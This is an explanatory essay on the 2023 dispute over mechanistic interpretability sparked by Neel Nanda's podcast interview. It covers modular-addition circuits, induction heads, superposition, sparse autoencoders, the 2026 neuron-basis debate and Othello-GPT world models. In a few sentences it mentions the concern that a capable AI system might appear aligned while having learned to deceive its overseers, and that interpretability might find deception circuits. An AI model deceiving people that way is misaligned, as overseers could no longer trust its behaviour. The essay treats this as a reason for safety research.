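# Neel Nanda on Machine Learning Street Talk (2023): the dispute over mechanistic interpretability

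## The 2023 interview and the disagreement

On 18 June 2023 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released *Neel Nanda* (2023), an interview of four hours and ten minutes with Neel Nanda, a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They discussed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the algorithms its internal parts carry out. Nanda defended the bet that a trained network has a structure people can find and understand, even though nobody designed it line by line. Many machine learning researchers thought this was hopeless.

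According to the chapter list, the episode opens with a walk, an initial explanation of reverse engineering and some listeners' questions. The studio interview starts after 21 minutes. It begins with grokking, in which a network suddenly goes from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. Next come 26 minutes on systematicity and compositionality, a debate that dates from the 1980s, and a short chapter on how models represent their "thoughts". Almost half an hour on whether language models learn world models is followed by 50 minutes on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. After chapters on transformers and in-context learning, the last 50 minutes cover superintelligence and existential risk. The show notes name only Tim Scarfe as interviewer and summarise only Nanda's side, so the sceptical case has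 to come from people who argued it in print.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody decides in advance what any one neuron will respond to.

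A large language model is a network that learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Most are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and its layers update the vectors of all the tokens in parallel. Information moves from one token to another by attention. As Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe it, each attention head computes three vectors for every token: a query (what information this position needs), a key (what information it has to offer) and a value (the content that travels if a query and a key match). In a formula:

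$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax turns each row of matching scores into weights that add up to one, so each token receives a weighted average of values from across the text. The designer specifies only this procedure, and training determines what the queries and keys represent.

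A layer's output does not replace the vector it started from. The two add up:

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+f_n(x_n)$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a separate podcast interview from September 2023, Nanda described drawing the residual stream as a big central channel with the layers as small detours at the side, because the running total is usually much larger than what any one layer contributes.

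A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Nanda's example in the interview was a sentence about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A model may represent that the text is English, that it has mentioned a European landmark, and that the next word should be a city. If each of these is a direction, a later neuron can detect it with a weighted sum, which is nearly all a neuron can do with its input. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation, such as continuing a phrase that has already occurred in the text.

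To look for a feature, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from a weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A powerful enough probe may also work out the answer by itself. Nanda remarked that GPT-3, attached as a probe to a very stupid model, could tell nouns from verbs whatever the model had learned. He therefore wanted probes too simple to do any computation of their own. A stronger check is a causal intervention, in which researchers change an internal activation and observe whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

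### What Nanda defended

According to the show notes, Nanda was optimistic that ambitious interpretability is possible, and cited his own work on how a small network does modular addition. He counted superposition among the biggest open problems in the field. If one neuron represents several unrelated features, neurons are the wrong units for analyzing a network, and nobody had yet found the right ones. He advised starting small, building rigorous foundations, and not assuming that a theoretical framework matches reality.

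Nanda likewise argued that people do not understand these models well enough to say confidently whether they will be dangerous. He thought models could probably have goals, in the sense of carrying out long plans towards some objective, but that any goals would be a by-product of training because no one knows how to build a model with a specific goal. He listed misuse, undesirable emergent properties and imperfect alignment as ways models could do harm. He asked for standards for what counts as a safe system before anyone deploys one, and had little patience for "philosophizing" about definitions of intelligence.

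Nanda explained his reasons in other interviews that year. In February, shortly before joining DeepMind, he spoke to Daniel Filan on AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk, and compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. He wanted to be able to understand a single trained network, however long that took. His safety concern was that it could be hard to tell from outside whether a capable system behaves well because it is aligned with what people want or because it has learned to deceive them.

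Nanda thought interpretability would be "reasonably useful" even if a team needed two years to search one system for signs of misalignment. A method that gave a decent answer in a day would be more useful, and automatic checks that other alignment researchers could run would be better still. By his count, the field had three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he wanted at least twenty. He also worried that insight into networks would help people build more powerful ones, and called this his strongest guess for how his own work might do net harm.

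The host of the September interview had listened to the June one and questioned Nanda about some of its claims. The host noted that Nanda had repeatedly said on Machine Learning Street Talk that a researcher must be willing to be surprised, and asked whether that was consistent with now praising hypotheses. Nanda said both were true, because someone with no idea what is going on will find it hard to notice what is surprising. When the host asked what mindset he had recommended in June, Nanda was unsure he remembered it and reconstructed it on the spot. He said a researcher should believe that real understanding is possible, go deep into one model before worrying about the rest, distrust results that look good, and know what a transformer can and cannot compute.

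Nanda also gave The Inside View his boldest statement of the year. He guessed that people could in theory answer most reasonable questions about why GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did any particular thing, and that the bottleneck was the researchers' lack of skill more than anything in the models. (By 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, he no longer hoped for full reverse engineering.)

### The argument from systematicity

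An old objection is that a network lacks the right kind of parts to find. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) compared two families of theories about the mind. In both, the mind contains representations. Classical theories describe these as built like sentences, from symbols that recur and combine, while connectionist theories describe them as states of a network of simple units, with no such level of symbols.

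Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On the classical view, this is because the first thought is something like $L(j,m)$, which contains the relation and the two people as actual constituents. A mind that has these constituents and the rule for combining them can also form $L(m,j)$. In a network, the thought is a pattern of activations, and nothing in the general design of networks requires the pattern for one thought to contain anything that the other could reuse. A network could therefore learn the first thought and be unable to form the second. Human minds do not seem to have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory that explains why.

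Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma. Either networks fail to match people on tasks that need recombination, and are poor models of thought, or they succeed only because they have implemented a classical symbol system, in which case the symbols explain the success and the network is just the means of running them. Only the first outcome should trouble an interpretability researcher, because a network that had implemented a symbol system would contain the sort of hidden algorithm that Nanda was looking for.

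The AI researcher Walid Saba argued in Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* that neural networks cannot be explained. In his account, explaining a decision means running an inference backwards, from the result to the parts that produced it. This is possible in a symbolic system, which keeps a record of how it combined the parts. Composition in a neural network is irreversible because the network adds numbers together, and infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give a neuron the same activation, such as 0.87.

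This objection overlooks what someone studying a trained network has besides the 0.87. The weights and inputs are also available, so anyone can rerun the computation and see what each term contributed. A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Even with every number recorded, there are many ways to divide a vector into meaningful directions, and arithmetic does not identify the one the network relies on.

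In 1993 the philosopher David Chalmers found a flaw in the 1988 argument. All parties accept that a network can implement a classical symbol system. But such a network still has the features Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about, so their argument, if sound, would lead to the absurd conclusion that the symbol system running on it is unsystematic too. Russin and colleagues report this reply and another from Robert Hadley, who points out that a classical system can also be programmed with gaps, so classical systems aren't necessarily systematic either. Paul Smolensky designed networks that bind words to roles by multiplying vectors, which gives them something like constituents without copying the classical design. After these replies, it is hard to see how general facts about networks could settle what a particular trained network contains.

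Modern networks have turned a dispute about principle into one about experimental results. Russin and colleagues judge that these networks have plausibly overcome the first half of the dilemma, partly through designs that favour compositional solutions and partly through metalearning, in which training across many tasks makes a network better at learning new ones. They suggest that ordinary training on huge amounts of text also works as a kind of metalearning.

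The best-known case is a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in *Nature* in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network is given a few examples from a made-up language and must then translate a new string. One nonsense word may stand for a coloured disc and another for "repeat the last disc three times". One of the colour words appears only by itself in the examples, so the network must infer how it combines with other words.

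In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the strongest version of this network on 100 randomly generated strings, each under every pairing of words with colours. The network got 51 strings right under every pairing, 24 under some and 25 under none. Some failures look very much like the missing "Mary loves John". The network handled one string of the form "x surround y after z thrice" when x, y and z were all the held-out colour, but when a familiar colour replaced x, its accuracy was at most 70% with the examples in a fixed order and at most 86% with them shuffled. The rules it was trained on all had outputs of two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or only once.

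These results are strong evidence against the claim that this network is systematic, but weaker evidence against networks in general. The model is small, with a fixed vocabulary and a single artificial task. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new strings, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. They also cite a score of 58% for GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

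Their more important point is that the dispute is about what produces the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. A speaker of a language with just four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb) might build them from a, b and R, or might have memorised all four. The behaviour is identical, but only the first account explains why nobody knows just three of the sentences. The philosopher Gareth Evans, whose similar example Russin and colleagues discuss, named two ways to tell such speakers apart. One is to introduce a new word and see how far its use spreads, and the other is to examine the speaker's internal states. Researchers could do little of the second with humans in the 1980s, but they can do it with a neural network, and mechanistic interpretability proposes to do so. The systematicity argument therefore gives no reason to skip examining a network's internals, though it does give a reason not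 to take good performance as proof of what one would find there.

### The argument from complexity

Even if networks do have meaningful parts, they may have too many. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who works on interpretability himself, reports the objection that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them quickly become too complex to be useful.

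A list of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, with instructions for the arithmetic, would describe the model completely but teach no one anything. Any account short enough to read must leave something out. A short account can leave out little of importance if the network runs on a few general rules. But if the network has absorbed millions of special cases, the shortest faithful account may be nearly as long as the network itself, just as the shortest account of a memorised list is the list. And if models improve partly by absorbing more special cases, they will become harder to explain as they improve. The omissions matter a good deal for safety, since a dangerous behaviour may be rare enough to be left out.

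Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists don't seem discouraged. He concedes that present methods may not provide the insight the field needs, but he treats that as a reason to look for better ones.

The reply is convincing about access. A biologist cannot stop a cell, copy it exactly, change one molecule and run it again, but researchers routinely do the equivalent with a network. The reply is less convincing about whether a network can be described briefly, because a deterministic system can still lack a short description. People also wrote only the training procedure, which produced the weights, so they did not build these networks in the sense that would help most. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, the host used Nanda's own terms for this, saying that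 people "grow" AI models rather than design them. Biology is also a mixed precedent, since it has produced a great deal of useful partial knowledge but no complete account of any animal.

Nanda told AXRP, however, that partial knowledge may be enough. Researchers might mainly need to find the circuits involved in deception or in a model's awareness of its own situation, which he thought was a much easier problem than explaining everything. He also expected that researchers would be able to automate much of the work by the time truly dangerous systems existed.

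Nanda accepted as legitimate the wider criticism that the field picks neat, algorithmic tasks in small models. He admitted that all the evidence was consistent with the methods working up to some threshold of difficulty and failing completely above it. But he had been pleasantly surprised that structure kept turning up where he had not expected any, first in image models and then in language models. This is some evidence for the methods, though it comes from the tasks the critics complained about. He thought it "completely plausible that the field is just doomed" but still considered it a bet worth making. On The Inside View, he put the limit further off, at models that have worked out the equivalent of 22nd-century quantum mechanics.

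### Three claims

Nanda and the sceptics disagree about at least three claims, which need different evidence. The decomposition claim is that researchers can take a network apart into pieces that people understand and that cause its behaviour. To test it, researchers must find such pieces, intervene on them, and measure how much of the network's behaviour the pieces account for. The world-model claim is that a network trained only to predict the next token can form an internal representation of whatever the text describes, while a sceptic would expect it to learn surface statistics. This claim could be true even of a network that nobody can decompose. The safety claim is that understanding a network's internals helps people find or prevent harmful behaviour that they would otherwise have missed. It does not follow from the other two, and in August 2025 Potts, though optimistic about the field,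 still had no success story to point to.

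## Networks taken apart: from modular addition to large language models

The best evidence for the decomposition claim comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Nanda, who cited this work in the interview, then worked out from the weights how the network does the addition.

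### Addition on a circle

A clock adds modulo 12: three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The network does something similar with 113 positions. Its first step, the embedding, turns the number $a$ into the sine and cosine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/P$ and $P = 113$. The whole number $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the inputs 0 to 112 go round the circle. It does the same with $b$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two angles, the attention layer and the neurons then combine them using identities from school trigonometry:

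$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. The last step compares that position with every possible answer $c$ and adds up the results for several frequencies. Apart from a weight for each frequency, the score is

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{P}\right)$$

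For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of $P$, so every cosine equals 1.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer is 2. With only $k=1$, 2 scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62. With both $k=1$ and $k=2$, 2 scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score only 0.40, because the two waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With 113 possible answers, a single frequency would give the highest-scoring wrong answers 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies. This network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

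Because regular patterns in the weights could be a by-product of something else, Nanda and colleagues ran ablations. They deleted or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss, which rises as predictions get worse. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, replacing the activation with a short formula in sines and cosines of one frequency raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. By their account, the output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing only them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

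These tests are unusually strong because the task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check all of them, and because they could use the explanation to predict the effect of removing each part. The 79 remaining neurons did not fit the formula well, and the researchers left them unchanged in the replacement test.

### Sudden generalisation

The network trained on 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. In a delayed jump called grokking, it became nearly perfect on the unseen sums only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

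Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data. From then until pass 9,400, the trigonometric circuit grew steadily while performance on new sums stayed flat. By the end of this period, the network had already learned the algorithm. Weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, then removed the memorised solution, and performance on new sums jumped.

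This supports Nanda's view that looking inside a network can reveal things its behaviour doesn't show, though the researchers had to know the finished circuit before they could track its growth. They also had no general way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures. It also credits Varma and colleagues with the explanation that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. Their account predicted that a network could "ungrok", losing its ability to generalise, and experiments confirmed this.

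### A different algorithm for the same task

A similar network can learn to add in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. The standard one learned Nanda's algorithm, which they call the Clock. In the other, they held the attention weights constant. The Clock has to multiply values that come from two different tokens, and attention makes that possible. Without it, the second network averaged the two points on the circle:

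$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint lies in to find the answer, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza. Its weakness is that the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ.

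The Pizza's scores should therefore contain a factor, $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, that the Clock's do not. When the researchers restricted the second network to one circle, a formula with this factor explained 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. A single circle gave the right answer for only 33% of sums, but three together reached 91%, because each works for some sums where the others fail.

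Both networks place the numbers on a circle, so someone who looked only at the embeddings would think they worked the same way. The Pizza is also an algorithm people can understand, so the decomposition claim still holds. But an explanation of one network may not hold for a similar one. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas at once or did something more complicated. Researchers who follow Nanda's advice to understand one model before worrying about the rest would still have to explain these differences.

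### Induction heads

One of the best-known circuits in real language models continues repeated patterns. After A B … A, it predicts B, so if a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" comes up again, it predicts "Lovelace". An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which Nanda co-wrote, argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. In small models with only attention layers, the heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse. Large models were much harder to analyse this way, so the researchers identified the heads in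 them by their copying behaviour.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim on 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on such tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

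The two studies conflict mainly because they measured different things. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads did matter more for that than function vector heads in most of the larger models. Many function vector heads also start out as induction heads during training, which makes the two easy to confuse. The induction circuit exists and works as its discoverers described, but they overstated its role. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so testing only small models would not have revealed the difference.

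### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Circuits are hard to trace if their parts have no clear meaning. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe superposition as one possible cause.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features. It can give each feature an arrow in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

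$$v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, a weighted sum along $v_1$ gives 1, while sums along the other two arrows give −0.5. A later neuron that ignores negative values therefore recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are present together, the sum along each of their arrows is only 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only when few features occur at once. It also makes individual neurons confusing, because the first one helps represent all three features.

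A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the arrows. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Df+b'$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $f$ records how strongly each one is present. In a common version, training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$ to minimise

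$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each entry and try to label it.

In early tests, dictionary features were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2023 Anthropic rated how well people could interpret the parts of a small language model, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median dictionary feature scored 12. Nanda found in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* that 92% of the features were spread over many neurons and only 4% corresponded well to a single one.

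But a convincing label is weak evidence on its own. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

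### The dispute over neurons in 2026

By 2026 some researchers thought the field had given up on neurons too early. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. In October, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, a car feature had seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

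He also retrained InceptionV1 with standard improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He thinks most of the apparent exceptions are neurons that grew offshoots during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

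This is a good explanation of how one neuron can acquire odd-looking responses, but it is flexible, because someone who looks hard enough can connect almost any two things. It would be more convincing if researchers could predict the offshoots in advance. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one thing.

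Cammarata works for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability for language models and the life sciences. The company therefore has a commercial interest in networks being easy to interpret, which makes outside checks more valuable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

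According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That figure, like Cammarata's 90%, depends heavily on what counts as understanding. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported Nanda's objection that the claim stretches "readable" too far.

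"Readable" can mean at least two things. A neuron is readable in a weak sense if a short description tells people when it fires. A network is readable in a stronger sense if people can follow it like a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why the first might not lead to the second. Even perfect features would have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Two features that never interact in practice could then have a large weight between them, and someone reading the weights would see a connection that serves no purpose.

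A sceptic of reductionism, the idea that one can explain a whole through its parts, could accept every neuron label and still doubt that the labels together explain the model. In November Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model can do without most of these neurons at any moment, which leaves less to explain. But a sceptic can point out that a code may use few symbols at a time and still be unreadable, and that the rise in loss could be small on average but large on rare inputs.

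Their other tests address meaning more directly. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This test is fairly easy, since text that activates a Colorado neuron should look very different from random text. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This is a causal intervention, so it is better evidence that the description captures what the neuron contributes. But it replaced only one neuron at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons at once in the modular addition network.

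In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether the sparsity result holds elsewhere. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number they needed rose in every family of ordinary, "dense" models.

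| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The increases differ partly because the families cover very different ranges of size. For a sceptic, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because someone explaining a prediction has to account for each neuron that contributes to it. These counts give the argument from complexity some support, although many neurons could still work together in a few simple patterns. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that every token passes through. With those included, Goodfire's procedure keeps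 about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking them all together would reduce the share needed to 12%.

Shone and Dunlap, two Anthropic researchers working partly through its Fellows Program, tested the older objections to using neurons to interpret models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

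This is good evidence against the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures. But a neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions, and knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain how the model recognised the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Because those neurons mostly represent related concepts, Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. That is encouraging for reductionists, but they would still need to show how the pieces combine to produce the answer.

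Even if neurons are fairly clean, superposition may exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but thinks that having it in the neurons too would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while Turner and colleagues are right that the connections between them are hard to read.

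All these tests also depend on the text given to the model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that one of the field's original aims was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently there, and a description that predicts it well on average gives little warning of this.

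## Othello-GPT and the question of world models

The most widely cited evidence for the world-model claim comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

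An Othello game is recorded as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. The list doesn't show the board, and one move can flip discs several squares away, so a reader has to work out the position to know which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue such lists without giving it the rules or showing it the board, then looked for a representation of the board inside the model.

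### Learning from lists of moves

Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

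To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. This excludes the crudest sceptical account, pure memorisation, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares to the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table. The network could still be using clever shortcuts that don't involve the board.

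Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. On the trained network, linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network but still near 26% on the random one.

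In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) recalls being unimpressed by this, because a non-linear probe might itself compute the board from a compressed copy of the moves. The comparison with the random network only partly addresses this objection, because training could have put the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

The better evidence came from experiments in which Li and colleagues edited the network's activations. For a chosen square, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the square as holding a disc of the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the old position. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000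 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the network cannot have memorised the legal moves, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### Mine and theirs

The failure of linear probes was awkward for mechanistic interpretability, which relies heavily on the idea that features are directions. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing extra computation on a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was non-linear. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, published in March 2023, reported about 20 hours of work that supported Olah's prediction.

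Nanda had noticed a neuron that fired on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. This made sense if the network tracked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, whichever colour that was.

The square E4 shows the difference. It starts with a white disc. Black opens with E3, which traps the disc and turns it black. White replies with D3, which leaves E4 black.

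| Move just played | Disc on E4 | Next to move | Label for E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays E3 | black | White | theirs |
| White plays D3 | black | Black | mine |

Nothing happens on E4 between the two rows, yet its label changes. Suppose the network stores "mine" as +1 and "theirs" as −1 along some direction. A black disc then gives −1 on one turn and +1 on the next, a white disc does the reverse, and no cut-off on that direction separates black from white. To recover the colour, a probe also needs to know whose turn it is. If $m$ is the stored value and $t$ is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then

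$$\text{colour}=t\times m$$

where +1 means black. A weighted sum can't multiply two features together, but a hidden layer can, and Nanda suspected that Li's non-linear probe had learned to do roughly this.

With the new labels, a linear probe was enough. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used Li's random-game network and reached up to 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for a linear probe on black and white. The black-and-white probe could still recognise empty squares, which probably explains most of the 75%. They also worked out how the network finds the empty squares. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the first attention layer only has to pass along which squares have already appeared in the list of moves. A probe that separated empty squares from filled ones was 76.8% accurate before this layer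 and 98.9% accurate after it.

Mitchell changed her mind on seeing the linear result. She and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a probe

The linear representation also made editing much simpler. Let $x$ be the residual stream at some layer, and $d$ the "mine versus theirs" direction for one square, scaled to length 1. Nanda's edit was

$$x'=x-(1+s)(x\cdot d)\,d$$

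The product $x\cdot d$ measures how far $x$ points along $d$. Because $d\cdot d=1$, the edited vector has

$$x'\cdot d=(x\cdot d)-(1+s)(x\cdot d)=-s\,(x\cdot d)$$

If the original value is 3, setting $s=1$ turns it into −3 and setting $s=2$ turns it into −6. Everything at right angles to $d$ stays the same. Nanda tried values of $s$ up to 16 and found that the choice mattered a fair bit. He called these edits the weakest part of the work because he had tried only a handful of positions.

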